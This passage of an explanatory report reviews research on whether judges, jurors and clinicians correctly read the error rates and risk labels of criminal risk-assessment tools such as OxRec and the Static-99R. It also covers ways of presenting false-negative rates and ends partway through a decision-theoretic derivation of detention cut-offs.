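No known study has given judges a risk tool's false-negative rate and checked whether they understood it. Researchers could easily run such a test. They could give judges OxRec's false-negative rate of 24%, the number of prisoners who reoffended and the number the tool rated low risk, then ask how many of every 100 people rated low risk reoffended. A judge who answered 24 instead of about five would have confused the percentage of reoffenders who were rated low risk with the percentage of people rated low risk who reoffended.

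Studies of risk tools have asked judges for opinions or decisions and jurors for estimates of a defendant's risk, but apparently none has asked either group about sensitivity or specificity. Other studies have tested judges and lawyers on error rates and base rates in forensic science or in invented probability problems. *The Communication of Risk to Legal Decision-Makers* (2024), a book chapter, notes that few studies have examined how judges and juries interpret risk.

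### Judges' opinions of risk evidence

In *Communicating violence risk*, a University of Alabama thesis, 403 American judges each read one of ten short cases about civil commitment. The cases differed in the person's level of risk and in how an expert expressed it. The expert gave a description, a plan for managing the risk, or a prediction in the form of a label, a probability or a frequency. The judges rated descriptions, plans and predictions as equally probative (useful as proof). Among the predictions, they rated labels highest, but no form of prediction led to stricter rulings than the others.

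The thesis also found that judges' fear of false negatives affected how restrictive their rulings were. But a judge can fear releasing a dangerous person without knowing how often a low rating is wrong.

Dolores, in *The impact of differential forms of risk communication on judicial decision-making*, found that judges who thought a psychologist's opinion was clear also tended to find it valuable and helpful. This is weak evidence that the judges understood the opinion, because a judge who reverses a percentage may still find the report clear.

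Jonnson and Viljoen (2020), in *What are Judges' Views of Risk Assessments*, surveyed 170 judges, nearly all of them American. Most favoured using tools at sentencing (81%) and before trial (72%). Half (51%) thought a tool's result should count for less than clinical opinion, and 8% thought it should count for more. Giving the tool less weight conflicts with the evidence that tools' scores predict violence better than unstructured judgment. But the survey did not define "clinical opinion", and some judges may have taken it to include the opinions of experts who use a tool.

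Ninety-four of the judges also commented in their own words. They criticized validity most often (31 comments), followed by bias (27), although the article's abstract puts bias first. One judge complained that judges "must blindly rely on the scientific accuracy of the assessor". These judges knew that a tool could be wrong, but the survey did not ask them how often or in which direction.

The second part of the study was an experiment with 139 of the judges. Each read about a teenager who had pleaded guilty to theft. In the high-risk version he had a history of violence and a suspected gang affiliation, and in the low-risk version he was remorseful and had a steady job. Some judges also read that an "empirically supported" tool had rated his risk as high or low, matching the description. All the judges then recommended a placement and a programme.

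| Judges who recommended | High-risk teenager | Low-risk teenager |
|---|---|---|
| Group home or custody, with a tool's rating | 56% | 0% |
| Group home or custody, without a rating | 49% | 3% |
| Intensive programme, with a tool's rating | 96% | 12% |
| Intensive programme, without a rating | 79% | 16% |

The rating made little difference to placements. Judges who saw a high rating recommended more intensive programmes and agreed more with each other, but the rating's effect on the link between risk level and programme narrowly missed statistical significance.

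The rating always matched the description, so judges could work out the teenager's risk without it. The case also included no figures on errors. A more revealing experiment would combine a low rating with worrying facts, as in the case of the Virginia prisoner who scored below the cut-off after telling a counsellor that he might not control himself. It would show how far judges rely on a low rating when they have reason to doubt it.

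Judges may generally give low ratings less weight than high ones. Jonnson and Viljoen cite two earlier studies, by Evans and Salekin and by Kwartner and colleagues, in which judges considered a statement about risk more probative in high-risk cases than in low-risk ones. The error rates of a tool like OxRec don't justify this, because its low ratings in Sweden changed the odds of violent reoffending slightly more than its high ratings did.

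### Familiarity with a tool in Virginia

Garrett and Monahan, in *Judging Risk*, surveyed the 161 Virginia judges who hear felony cases, and 85 replied. Virginia uses a risk tool to identify drug and property offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. The official training on the tool consisted of two slides. Eight in ten respondents said they were familiar or very familiar with it. About half said they always or almost always considered its result, and about a third said they relied mainly on their own experience.

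The survey included no question about how often the tool is wrong. Virginia's sentencing commission had published enough data in 2012 to calculate this. In the next table, reoffending means a new felony conviction within three years, and the last row is calculated from the three above it.

| | Drug offenders | Larceny and fraud offenders |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated low | 63% | 43% |
| Of those rated low, share who reoffended (false omission rate) | 12% | 19% |
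| Of those rated higher, share who reoffended | 44% | 38% |
| Of those who reoffended, share rated low (false-negative rate) | 32% | 27% |

Low ratings were wrong less often for drug offenders, but the tool missed a larger share of the drug offenders who reoffended, partly because it rated so many drug offenders low. A judge who uses the tool every week could honestly claim to be familiar with it without knowing either figure.

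Sentencing records are also a poor test of whether judges understand risk ratings, because a judge who understands a low rating may still have nowhere to send the offender. In the year to mid-2016, only 42% of the Virginia offenders whom the tool rated low received an alternative sentence, and the rate for individual judges ranged from 7% to 85%. Some judges may have distrusted or misunderstood the tool, and some may have lacked suitable alternatives. Seven in ten judges rated the local alternatives, such as drug treatment, as less than adequate, and Garrett and Monahan found that alternative sentences were more common where treatment was more available.

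Garrett and Monahan also describe a survey by Chanenson and Hyatt of 137 judges in 37 states. Many of the judges thought their own judgment was more accurate than a tool, but research comparing tools with unstructured judgment suggests the opposite. The judges were more willing to use tools to release low-risk people, the use in which false negatives matter most, than to imprison high-risk ones.

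### Jurors' estimates of a defendant's risk

Studies of jurors come closer to testing comprehension, because jurors' answers can be compared with an expert's figure. For *Does the Format of the Message Affect What Is Heard?*, Batastini, Hoeffner and colleagues (2019) recruited 103 people who had served on criminal juries. The participants read about a defendant charged with a felony and then received an expert's testimony about his risk of violence. The expert estimated the risk at 17% within seven years and 31% within ten. The former jurors' estimates ranged from about 40% to 62%.

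Only some of the former jurors received the expert's numbers; the others learned the risk category of the person assessed or what interventions he needed. Those who received numbers gave the lowest estimates, but even they overestimated the risk. In a second study, 199 participants, most of them undergraduates, also overestimated the risk, though by slightly less.

The reversal that Eddy suspected in physicians cannot easily explain these answers, because the expert gave jurors the chance that the defendant would reoffend, and they had no sensitivity to mistake for it. They may have forgotten the figure, misunderstood it or not believed it. A juror might disbelieve it, for example, because he thinks the defendant is more likely to reoffend than other people with the same score. Asking participants to repeat the expert's figure before giving their own would help separate these explanations.

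*Communicating violence risk during testimony* (Batastini, Vitacco and colleagues, 2019) reports more encouraging results from a second experiment, with 155 former jurors. They listened to a recorded expert explain a defendant's VRAG result and could follow a transcript. Those told only that his risk was "medium", or only what interventions he needed, severely overestimated the chance of violence. Overall, participants tended to follow the expert's opinion. According to Palo Alto University's *Fairness, objectivity, and probability*, a summary with long extracts from the article, the researchers found no clear evidence of base-rate neglect.

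This is reassuring, but the task was easier than interpreting a false-negative rate. The groups given numbers heard a probability for the defendant, so they did not have to combine an error rate with a base rate. The testimony they heard also mentioned the risk of violence in the general population. Someone could repeat the expert's probability correctly and still be unable to say what a sensitivity of 76% means.

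When the researchers asked about violence over an unlimited period, the former jurors gave much higher estimates, which the article also describes as overestimates. That criticism is harder to accept, because the chance of violence can only rise as the period gets longer. The expert had given figures only for seven and ten years, so the jurors had no correct figure to rely on.

Better estimates did not lead to different decisions. Former jurors who heard different versions of the testimony gave similar answers about sentencing and release. The researchers suggest that the seriousness of the crime may have mattered more to them, so their decisions are a poor measure of what they understood.

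Palo Alto University's *Communication Format Influences Perceptions of Offender Risk* describes an experiment by Varela and colleagues with 211 people reporting for jury duty. Participants read a tutorial on the Static-99R, the revised Static-99, and a description of a sexual offender who had scored either 1 or 6. They rated the offender as riskier with a score of 6 than with a score of 1 only if they were given a label. Among those who read reoffending rates, or a comparison with other sexual offenders, risk ratings were about the same for both scores.

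Palo Alto University's *Juror Ratings of Risk Appear Dependent Upon Communication Format in Static-99R Reports* adds that participants seemed to neglect or misunderstand comparisons with other offenders, especially when these indicated low risk. Laypeople expect sexual offenders to reoffend far more often than the measured rate of about 11.5%, so part of the reason may be that they don't believe a low figure even when they understand it.

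*'He seems odd'* (2021) reports earlier findings that both mock and actual jurors gave little weight to actuarial estimates when deciding whether to commit sexual offenders. The jurors may have misunderstood the estimates, or they may have understood and rejected them.

### Judges and the error rates of forensic science

*Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski, Dobbin and colleagues, 2001) is the most direct test of judges on error rates, though it did not involve risk tools. It surveyed a representative sample of 400 American state judges about the factors that *Daubert* lists for judging scientific evidence. The judges strongly supported their role in keeping bad science out of court. When they were asked to show how they would apply the factors, only 4% showed a clear understanding of error rate, and 5% of falsifiability, the idea that a scientific claim must be open to disproof.

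The 4% figure doesn't mean that the other 96% of judges would misread an error rate in a report. Explaining a term clearly in an interview is harder than recognising what a number refers to, and some of the judges' answers may have been vague but not wrong. *Daubert* also doesn't define "error rate", so a judge who had read the decision carefully would still not have learned the difference between a false negative and a false positive.

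The survey is also 25 years old. The Center for Statistics and Applications in Forensic Evidence (CSAFE), an American research centre, has since summarised a national survey in which judges estimated the error rates of common forensic methods. *Judges and Forensic Science Education* (CSAFE, 2021) reports that the judges considered DNA the most reliable evidence and bitemarks and shoeprints the least. On average, they underestimated the error rates of most methods. Laypeople, lawyers and some forensic practitioners underestimated them by more, according to CSAFE (2025).

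This survey tested what judges knew about particular methods, not whether they understand a rate when an expert gives them one. A judge can correctly guess that fingerprint examiners seldom make mistakes and still misread the figure in court by reversing it.

Judges may not make the same error about risk tools. If they think a tool makes fewer mistakes than it does, they will trust low ratings too much and release people they should have looked at more closely, but if they overestimate defendants' risk, as the former jurors did, they will trust low ratings too little. Neither finding comes from judges who were deciding about a low rating.

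Judges may rely on a method's reputation when they do not understand the method. *What Do the Gatekeepers See?* reports interviews with 41 judges in a state that admits scientific evidence if specialists generally accept it. The judges relied heavily on the general reputation of a type of forensic evidence and often did not understand it. They could rely on a risk tool's good reputation in the same way, regardless of the share of offenders it misses.

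### Base rates and probability problems

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five common errors of judgment. One was judging probability by resemblance, which leads people to neglect base rates. The judges were somewhat less prone to this error than laypeople, but it still significantly affected their answers. The problems were invented and did not involve risk tools, so the study shows that judges can neglect base rates, but it does not measure how often they do so when reading a tool's score.

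In *Lawyers' probability misconceptions and the implications for legal education*, Hawkins and Hawkins (1998) tested lawyers and concluded that they did not understand probability well enough for their work. One question was the taxi problem, which asks how likely it is that a taxi was blue, given that a witness said it was. Most people answer 80%, which is the witness's accuracy, but the correct answer is 41%. A tool's high rating resembles the witness's statement, and the base rate resembles the share of taxis that are blue. A lawyer who answers 80% could similarly mistake a tool's sensitivity for the probability that a person rated high-risk will reoffend.

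Some respondents may have answered wrongly because they applied a legal standard of proof. Hawkins and Hawkins noticed that some used the criminal standard, although the case was civil. These respondents were judging whether there was enough proof, when they had been asked how probable something was. Researchers who test lawyers on risk tools will face the same problem if they ask whether a defendant is "dangerous" instead of asking for a number.

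The article also analyses a Dutch case about whether a driver was a man or a woman. The judges confused the chance that someone would report a female driver as male with the chance that a driver reported as male was female. They also ignored how many drivers in the Netherlands are men. These are the two errors that matter for risk tools, and the Dutch court in the tyre-track case seems to have made one of them. But legal scholars and statisticians write about such cases because something went wrong, so the cases cannot show how common the errors are.

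A note in the same article reports that American judges had put the standard of proof for murder at a probability of 0.92. The statistician Colin Aitken asked whether this meant that one in 13 convicted murderers was innocent, but thought it more likely that judges had no good intuitive sense of what such figures mean. If 0.92 is the minimum for a conviction, many convictions will rest on stronger evidence, so fewer than 8% of the people convicted would be innocent, assuming that the judges' probabilities are accurate. Similarly, people who score above a risk tool's cut-off have a higher average risk than the cut-off itself.

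Poor arithmetic probably does not explain lawyers' difficulties. In *Numeracy and Legal Decision Making*, Rowell and Bregant gave a standard three-question test to 152 law students at the University of Illinois, who averaged 2.41 correct answers. Members of the public had averaged 1.28 when researchers first used the test. The hardest question asked students to convert 1 in 1,000 to a percentage, and 31% got it wrong. None of the questions involved a conditional probability, so a student could answer all three correctly and still confuse the false-negative rate, which is the chance that someone who reoffends was rated low risk, with the chance that someone rated low risk will reoffend.

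Rowell and Bregant also asked the students to advise a mental hospital on a patient who might be violent. The law required the hospital to release him unless he posed an "unreasonable risk". Some students read that nine of every ten similar patients commit no violence in the first months after discharge, and others read the same figure as 90%. Neither the wording nor the students' scores on the test made a significant difference to their advice.

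In research on lawyers' numeracy, this question is the closest to a low risk rating. But the students received the equivalent of a negative predictive value, which was the figure they needed, so the question did not test whether they could work it out from a false-negative rate.

In another question, the students advised a client who could accept $5,000 or go to trial for $10,000. Students who read that one in four similar cases fails were much more inclined to settle (3.88 on a scale from 0 to 6) than those who read that three in four succeed (2.33). The wording made at least as much difference among students with perfect scores on the number test as among the rest. A lawyer might likewise react differently to "95% of people rated low do not reoffend" and "5% do", even after working out that they mean the same thing.

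### How surveys differ from hearings

A judge may make fewer mistakes in court than on a questionnaire, because an opposing lawyer can ask an expert whether a percentage describes everyone who reoffended or everyone with a certain rating. This is a serious reason to doubt that scores on written problems predict judges' behaviour, but it depends on the lawyer noticing the mistake. Lawyers did poorly on Hawkins and Hawkins's questions, and they seldom challenge the HCR-20 in court.

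Advocates can also add to misunderstanding. In Thompson and Schumann's second experiment, most of the students accepted a faulty defence argument after reading it. Nobody seems to have tested whether opposing arguments about a tool's errors leave judges better or worse informed.

Jury studies leave out deliberation as well. A juror who reads a figure correctly might persuade the other eleven or be persuaded by them. The 155 former jurors heard a recording of one expert, with no opposing expert and no discussion. According to Palo Alto University's summary of that study, judges receive risk evidence more often than jurors do, so results from jurors may not apply to the people who use this evidence most.

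Judges in court might do better or worse than those surveyed, depending on how much time they have. Jonnson and Viljoen's survey took 15 to 20 minutes, and 31 of the 170 judges failed at least one question that checked whether they had taken in the case. Judges preparing a sentence would probably read more carefully. At a busy bail hearing, a judge may have less time than the survey allowed, and a mistake about a rating could easily go unnoticed.

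The judges who take part may also differ from those who do not. Only about 7% of the judges whom Jonnson and Viljoen invited gave usable answers, compared with 18% for *Communicating violence risk* and 53% for the Virginia survey. Judges who are interested in risk tools are probably more likely to answer, so judges in general may be less familiar with the tools than the surveys suggest. Gatowski and colleagues had a much higher response rate, 71% for the interviews, so their result is less likely to reflect an unusual group of judges.

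Judges who prefer labels may still understand the numbers. A commitment hearing ends in a decision to detain or release, and a judge may find a label easier to connect with that decision. Many clinicians avoid probabilities because they doubt that research supports such precise figures and worry that the precision would mislead the court, and a judge could share that doubt.

The preference still matters because a label does not give the probability that the person will offend. The judge has to estimate that probability, and former jurors who heard only "medium" estimated it far too high. Researchers could find out whether judges would do the same by using the 403-judge design and asking each judge to write down the chance of violence that the label conveyed.

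## Ways of presenting error rates, and their effects on decisions

How an expert words an error rate can affect what a judge understands, what the judge decides, or both. Researchers have mostly tested these effects separately. Some gave people a calculation and counted the correct answers, while others described the same risk in different words and compared the decisions. A format can do well on one test and badly on the other. For example, counts such as "20 out of 100 people" make the arithmetic easier, but they may also make a person seem more dangerous than the equivalent percentage does.

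### Why counts make the sum easier

Suppose a judge wants to know how often OxRec's low ratings are wrong. A judge who has only percentages needs three of them: the base rate (12%), the false-negative rate (24%) and the specificity (61%). The sum is:

0.12 × 0.24 / (0.12 × 0.24 + 0.88 × 0.61) = 5%

Natural frequencies are counts of people from one starting group. Out of 1,000 released prisoners, 29 people with a low rating reoffended violently and 537 did not, so the sum becomes:

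29 / (29 + 537) = 5%

The counts already include the base rate. The 537 is large because 880 of the 1,000 prisoners did not reoffend violently.

Counts lose this advantage if the writer uses a separate base of 100 for each group. In this form, 24 of every 100 reoffenders and 61 of every 100 non-reoffenders had a low rating, which omits how many more non-reoffenders there were. A reader who combines the two numbers will conclude that 24 / (24 + 61) = 28% of people with a low rating reoffended, the same wrong answer that someone who ignores the base rate would get.

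McDowell and Jacobs (2016) set out to reconcile twenty years of research on natural frequencies in *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* *How general is the natural frequency effect?*, by Stegmüller, Binder and Krauss, reports that in McDowell and Jacobs's 2017 meta-analysis, 24% of people solved problems presented with natural frequencies, compared with 4% for problems presented with probabilities. Even with natural frequencies, about three in four people got the answer wrong.

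Natural frequencies may be least helpful to the people who most need help with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, gave Bayesian reasoning problems to 342 college students and found that natural frequencies mainly helped those who were already good with numbers.

The benefit of counts also depends on the question. Stegmüller and colleagues asked people what share of a whole population had two characteristics at once, such as the share of all prisoners who were rated low and reoffended (29 of 1,000, or 2.9%). Counts had no general advantage for these questions, and people reading a two-by-two table seemed to do better with percentages. Judges usually need to know about people with a particular rating, and the evidence for counts is much stronger for questions of that kind.

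### Half an hour of training

If a report gives only percentages, a judge has to convert them into counts without help. *How to teach Bayesian reasoning* (Steib, Büchter and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that tested whether students can learn to do this. The trial was part of the German project TrainBayes and randomly assigned 255 law students and 260 medical students to one of four computer courses or to no course. The courses took about 32 minutes on average.

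One course taught natural frequencies without a diagram. Another taught the probability tree used in schools, which has percentages on its branches. The other two combined counts with a diagram: one used a *unit square*, whose areas match the shares of people, and the other used a *double tree*.

A double tree for OxRec would start with 1,000 prisoners at the top and split them into 120 who reoffended violently and 880 who did not. The next row would split the 120 into 91 rated high and 29 rated low, and the 880 into 343 rated high and 537 rated low. Below that, the branches would join again by rating, giving 434 people rated high and 566 rated low. A reader can divide the 29 missed reoffenders by the 120 above them to get the false-negative rate, or by the 566 below them to get the false omission rate.

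The tests gave students only percentages, and an answer counted as correct only if it was within half a percentage point of the true figure. In one task, students had to work out how likely an offender flagged by COMPAS was to reoffend, given a base rate of 42%, a sensitivity of 70% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The correct answer was 84%. The 10% understates the tool's errors, since ProPublica measured much higher false-positive rates.

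The next table shows the share of correct answers that the trial's statistical model estimates for students with average school grades in mathematics.

| Course | Before | Straight after | About eight weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double tree with counts | 15% | 72% | 57% |
| Probability tree | 15% | 58% | 38% |
| Counts without a diagram | 15% | 56% | 34% |
| Unit square with counts | 15% | 54% | 33% |
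| No course | 15% | 26% | 25% |

Students who took no course also improved, probably through practice, because some questions appeared in more than one test. Only the double-tree course clearly beat the others. In the short term, it worked about equally well for students with good and poor mathematics grades. LMU Munich's *Probability training* (2024), a press release about the trial, claims that probability trees help only students with advanced mathematical knowledge, but in the table, students with average grades improved a great deal with them.

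The courses with diagrams, including the probability tree, were also better at stopping students from giving the sensitivity as the answer. Teaching with counts alone reduced this error no more than taking no course did. A judge makes the same kind of mistake by reading a false-negative rate, which is the share of reoffenders who were rated low risk, as the share of people rated low risk who reoffend.

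The law students did worse than the medical students throughout, mostly because their mathematics grades were lower. Law students who took the course on counts alone gained no lasting benefit over those who took no course. Practising judges might learn more or less than students who were paid to take part. Even with the best course, more than four in ten answers were wrong after eight weeks. Still, a judge would probably learn more about error rates from half an hour with a double tree than from the two slides Virginia gave its judges on their risk tool.

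### Graphs

A report writer can include a graph so that the judge doesn't have to draw anything. Hilton, Frank and colleagues (2017), in *Using Graphs to Improve Violence Risk Communication*, tested four graphs on 442 undergraduates. Each student recommended a level of security for each of two offenders whose risk differed by one category on an actuarial tool. The researchers counted a decision as effective if the riskier offender got more security. Students who were weaker with numbers distinguished most clearly between the two offenders when they saw a bar graph of probabilities.

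The researchers then tested the bar graph on 54 forensic clinicians and found no overall effect. More experienced staff did seem to benefit. Without the graph, the tool's result made no difference to their decisions, but with it they tended to give the riskier offender more security. This would be encouraging if it held up in a larger study. A sample of 54 clinicians is too small to say much about a subgroup.

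In the experiment with 155 former jurors, some heard the expert's figures with a bar chart and a medical example to explain base rates. Their estimates of risk were no different from those of jurors who heard the figures alone, according to Palo Alto University. Diagrams may have helped the German students because, unlike the jurors, they had to calculate the answer.

An *icon array* might work better than a bar chart for presenting an error rate. It is a grid of small figures, one for each person, with some coloured. Steib and colleagues accept that icon arrays may help readers more than other diagrams, but left them out of the trial because they take too long to draw by hand. An expert could use a computer to print 1,000 figures with the 29 missed reoffenders coloured, but the judge might then imagine 29 attacks.

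### "20 out of 100" and "20% likely"

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, gave forensic clinicians case summaries of psychiatric patients and asked how likely each patient was to harm someone within six months of leaving hospital. They sent questionnaires to all 1,487 members of an American association of forensic psychiatrists, and 409 replied.

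The clinicians gave lower probabilities when the answer scale had more options at the low end, and lower estimates when they were asked for a number of patients instead of a probability. Instruction in making such judgments did not remove the effect of the scale. A percentage based on an expert's own judgment may therefore be less precise than it looks.

The same risk seemed more dangerous when it was stated as a count than as a percentage. Clinicians were more likely to keep a patient in hospital if they read that 20 out of 100 similar patients would be violent than if they read that the patient was 20% likely to be violent. Neither version requires any calculation, so easier arithmetic cannot explain the difference. Slovic and colleagues thought that counts were more frightening because a reader of "20 out of 100" can picture 20 violent people.

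Monahan, Heilbrun and others tested that explanation in a 2002 follow-up, *Communicating violence risk*, with 226 clinical psychologists. If frightening images are the cause, a vivid description of violence should have the same effect as a count. Both made psychologists more cautious, but only those who worked in forensic facilities. The researchers suggested why this group might be especially sensitive, but the images can't be a complete explanation if most readers are unaffected by them.

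The best evidence on judges comes from the University of Alabama thesis with 403 judges, also called *Communicating violence risk*. Judges ruled more strictly when given predictions than when given descriptions or plans, but no more strictly when given frequencies than when given probabilities or labels. The study had only about 80 judges for each type of message, so it could have missed a small difference, but it gives no evidence that frequencies alarm judges as they alarmed clinicians.

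Experts can also choose whether to state a risk as the chance of violence or the chance of no violence. In *The Effect of Framing Actuarial Risk Probabilities on Involuntary Civil Commitment Decisions*, Scurich and John (2011) found that people were more willing to commit someone when they read the chance of violence. Wording had a similar effect on law students advising a client on a settlement. An expert can easily avoid the problem by giving both figures, for example that 5 of every 100 people rated low risk reoffended violently and 95 did not.

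### What "high risk" means to different readers

The Alabama judges rated labels above the other forms of prediction. *The case against categorical risk estimates* (Scurich, 2018) says that two of the most widely used tools, the HCR-20 and the Static-99, require assessors to report labels.

Judges who receive only a risk label have to estimate the probability themselves. McPhee, Heilbrun and colleagues studied this in *What's Risk Got to Do With It* (2023) with 309 people who work in American juvenile courts, most of them probation officers and 15% of them judges or magistrates. Each read about a 15-year-old boy arrested for the first time, for simple assault. The report called his risk low, moderate, high or very high. Participants estimated how likely he was to reoffend within a year and how likely they were to order or recommend placing him away from home.

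The label had no simple, significant effect on placement. Participants gave higher estimates for higher labels, and those who gave higher estimates were more likely to favour placement. Two people who read the same label could reach different decisions because they had different probabilities in mind. The researchers also excluded another 221 people for failing basic questions about the case, and 123 of them had failed the question about the boy's risk level, even though it was given as a single word.

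Assessors also differ in how they categorize risk, because each tool sets different cutoffs between categories. Blais, Babchishin and Hanson (2021), in *Improving Our Risk Communication*, describe a comparison of five actuarial tools on 468 men with a history of sexual offending. Fewer than 5% of the men were rated high on all five tools or low on all five. In another comparison, two tools put between 23% and 71% of people in the same category, depending on the pair.

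The same label can mean different things even within one tool. The threshold for "high risk" of violent reoffending within two years is 30% in the Dutch version of OxRec and 50% in the public OxRec calculator. A man with a 40% chance of reoffending violently in that period is therefore high risk only under the Dutch version.

### The case against labels

Scurich argues that experts should stop using labels such as "high risk." He says the labels have no agreed meaning, and he cites studies in which sorting people into categories made predictions no more accurate than the original scores. His main objection is that a label hides a value judgment. Whoever decides that "high risk" starts at 30% has decided how many missed offenders are worth accepting to avoid a false alarm. Scurich thinks the jury should make that decision, and that science can't settle it.

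A judge who is told only that a person's risk is "low" can't see that someone chose how many missed offenders to accept. This is a strong argument against reporting a label without a number.

The argument is weaker against using labels at all. People reporting for jury duty distinguished between a low and a high Static-99R score only when given labels. The HCR-20's final rating also involves more than sorting scores into categories, because the assessor can consider facts the item scores miss. Scurich answers that the flaws of other formats do not justify keeping this one. But an expert can give the label and the number together, with the cut-off that separates "low" from "high".

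Combining formats seems to do no harm. Former jurors who heard only a plan for managing the defendant's risk overestimated the chance of violence, but those who also heard a label and a probability did not, according to Palo Alto University. The researchers advise experts to give both a plan and a figure.

Some developers now favour percentages over risk categories. In *Improving risk assessment in forensic mental health*, Sivak and colleagues (2026) tested an updated version of FoVOx, an actuarial tool for patients leaving forensic psychiatric care. They recommend giving courts the predicted percentage because categories lose information and professionals interpret them differently. They also warn against using the percentage alone as a threshold, because it does not show how serious the violence might be.

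### The five-level system

Another response is to give labels a fixed meaning. The Justice Center of the Council of State Governments, an American organisation, proposed five standard levels for use with any risk tool. *Consistency and Construct Validity of the Five-Level System for Risk Communication* (Hogan and Olver, 2021) sets out the levels, which refer to "needs", meaning problems linked to offending, such as having criminal friends.

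| Level | Chance of reoffending within two years | Typical person |
|---|---|---|
| I | Below 5% | Generally law-abiding, with about the same risk as the public |
| II | 5–30% | One or two needs |
| III | 30–49% | Several needs, average for people in the justice system |
| IV | 50–84% | Many severe needs |
| V | 85% or more | Most major needs, severe and long-standing |

A judge who knows the system learns more from "Level II" than from "low", but the bands are so wide that two people at Level II could have risks of 6% and 29%. The Dutch version of OxRec uses similar cutoffs for general reoffending, and its "low" category covers everyone in Levels I and II.

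The system has worked better for some tools than for others. Blais and colleagues report that two closely related tools, the Static-99R and the Static-2002R, agreed more often after their developers adopted the levels. Hogan and Olver compared the Static-99R with a tool of a different design, the Violence Risk Scale–Sexual Offense Version, on 1,404 men who had committed sexual offences. The two tools assigned the same level to just over a third of the men.

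Both tools predict sexual reoffending, which is too rare for the original bands, so their developers dropped Level V, split Level IV in two and used five-year risks. On the Static-99R, Level I means a risk of about 2% or less of a new sexual offence within five years. A judge who applied the original table to a Level I score would get the offence, the period and the percentage wrong.

Changing the labels can affect people whose risk has not changed. Hogan and Olver describe a study at an outpatient clinic for sexual violence, where probation officers used assessments to help decide on supervision and compulsory treatment. For 45% of the people studied, scores that used to put them in the lowest of five categories now put them in Level III, the middle one.

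The system's bands give the chance that a person at a certain level will reoffend, so at the low levels they work like a false omission rate. Even if the system were perfectly consistent, it would not show how many reoffenders a tool misses. Most reoffenders could still come from Levels I and II if most of the population were at those levels.

### One finding in four wordings

An expert could describe OxRec's 29 missed reoffenders in any of these ways. The right-hand column is a prediction based on errors people make with similar figures.

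| What the report says | What a judge might think |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity: "The tool rated 76% of violent reoffenders high risk." | The tool finds most dangerous people, so a low rating is safe. A judge who reverses the figure will think that 76% of people rated high reoffend violently, when 21% do. |
| False-negative rate: "The tool rated 24% of violent reoffenders low risk." | The tool misses a quarter of dangerous people, so this defendant could easily be one. A judge who reverses the figure will put his risk at 24%, almost five times too high. |
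| False omission rate: "Of people rated low risk, 5% reoffended violently." | This defendant probably won't be violent. The judge has the right figure for him but can't tell that the tool missed a quarter of reoffenders, or that the average risk was only 12%. |
| Counts: "Of 1,000 released prisoners, 120 reoffended violently. The tool had rated 29 of them low risk, along with 537 people who did not reoffend violently." | About 5% of people with this rating reoffend violently, and the tool missed about a quarter of reoffenders. The judge may also picture the 29 people and their victims. |

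Counts are the only format that lets a judge work out both the false-negative rate and the false omission rate. Many readers would still fail to do the calculation, so the report should also state both rates.

### A model paragraph

A report on a Swedish prisoner with a low rating could include this paragraph:

> OxRec rated Mr A low risk, meaning that it put his chance of a new conviction for a violent crime within a year of release below 10%. Researchers tested the tool on prisoners released in Sweden between 2001 and 2009. Of every 1,000 prisoners, 120 had a new conviction for violence within a year and 880 did not. The tool rated 566 of the 1,000 low risk. Of these, 29 reoffended violently (5%) and 537 did not (95%). The tool therefore missed 29 of the 120 people who reoffended violently, about one in four. It rated the other 434 high risk, and 343 of them did not reoffend violently (79%).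 Those 343 were 39% of the 880 people who did not reoffend violently. These figures describe a group of people and cannot show whether Mr A will reoffend. They count only convictions, so they leave out violence that did not lead to one.

The paragraph puts the 5% before the one in four because the 5% applies to people with Mr A's rating. A judge who reads the 5% first is less likely to mistake the false-negative rate for Mr A's personal risk. For a defendant rated high, the writer should start with the 434 people who had that rating. If the tool has a moderate category, the writer also needs to state whether "missed" includes people rated moderate.

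That paragraph is a lot to read at a busy bail hearing. A shorter version could keep the sentences about the 120, the 566 and the 434, and show the rest in a double tree on the same page. No study seems to have tested a paragraph like this on judges, and the evidence for each part comes mostly from students, jurors and clinicians.

### Whether it would lead to more detention

A defence lawyer might object that a judge who reads about missed offenders will detain more people, including many who would never have been violent. Some evidence supports this. Clinicians kept more patients in hospital when the risk was given as a count, and in the Alabama thesis, judges' fear of false negatives affected how restrictive their rulings were. The sentence about one violent reoffender in four is also the easiest to remember and to quote out of context.

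But leaving the figures out could be worse for defendants, since former jurors who weren't given them guessed far too high. A judge told that 5% of similar people reoffended violently may find the figure lower than expected. The model paragraph also includes the number of people wrongly rated high, which was 343, or about 12 for each missed reoffender. A writer who is still worried could add that detaining everyone rated low would mean holding 537 people who would not have been violent to stop 29 who would.

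Judges might detain more often after reading the paragraph even if they understood it. Some may have assumed that a low rating is never wrong, and they would be right to become more cautious. An experiment could test whether misunderstanding was the cause by giving some judges the full paragraph, some a version without the missed offenders and some only the word "low". Each judge would write down Mr A's chance of violence before deciding whether to release him. If judges who read the full paragraph wrote 5% and still detained him more often, the cause would be the weight they give to a missed offender, not a misreading of the figures.

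## How heavily a missed offender should count

A judge who fully understands a tool's error rates still has to decide whom to detain. That decision depends on how bad it is to release someone who goes on to offend, compared with detaining someone who would not have. Anyone who sets a cut-off score makes the same comparison, knowingly or not.

### Deriving a cut-off from two costs

Decision theory gives a simple rule. Let C1 be the loss from detaining someone who would not have offended, C2 the loss from releasing someone who goes on to offend, and *p* the probability that this defendant will offend if released.

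1. If the judge detains him, the decision is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C1.
2. If the judge releases him, the decision is a mistake with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C2.
3. Detention has the lower expected cost when *p* × C2 is greater than (1 − *p*) × C1.
4. Solving for *p*, the judge should detain when:

*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold for detention depends only on how bad a missed offence is relative to a wrongful detention, so neither harm has to be valued on its own. Someone who thinks a missed offence is three times as bad as a wrongful detention would detain people whose risk of offending is above 1/4, or 25%. If they instead thought a wrongful detention was ten times as bad as a missed offence, their threshold would be 10/11, or 91%. The second view resembles the jurist William Blackstone's maxim that it is better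 for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, although he was writing about punishment for past crimes.

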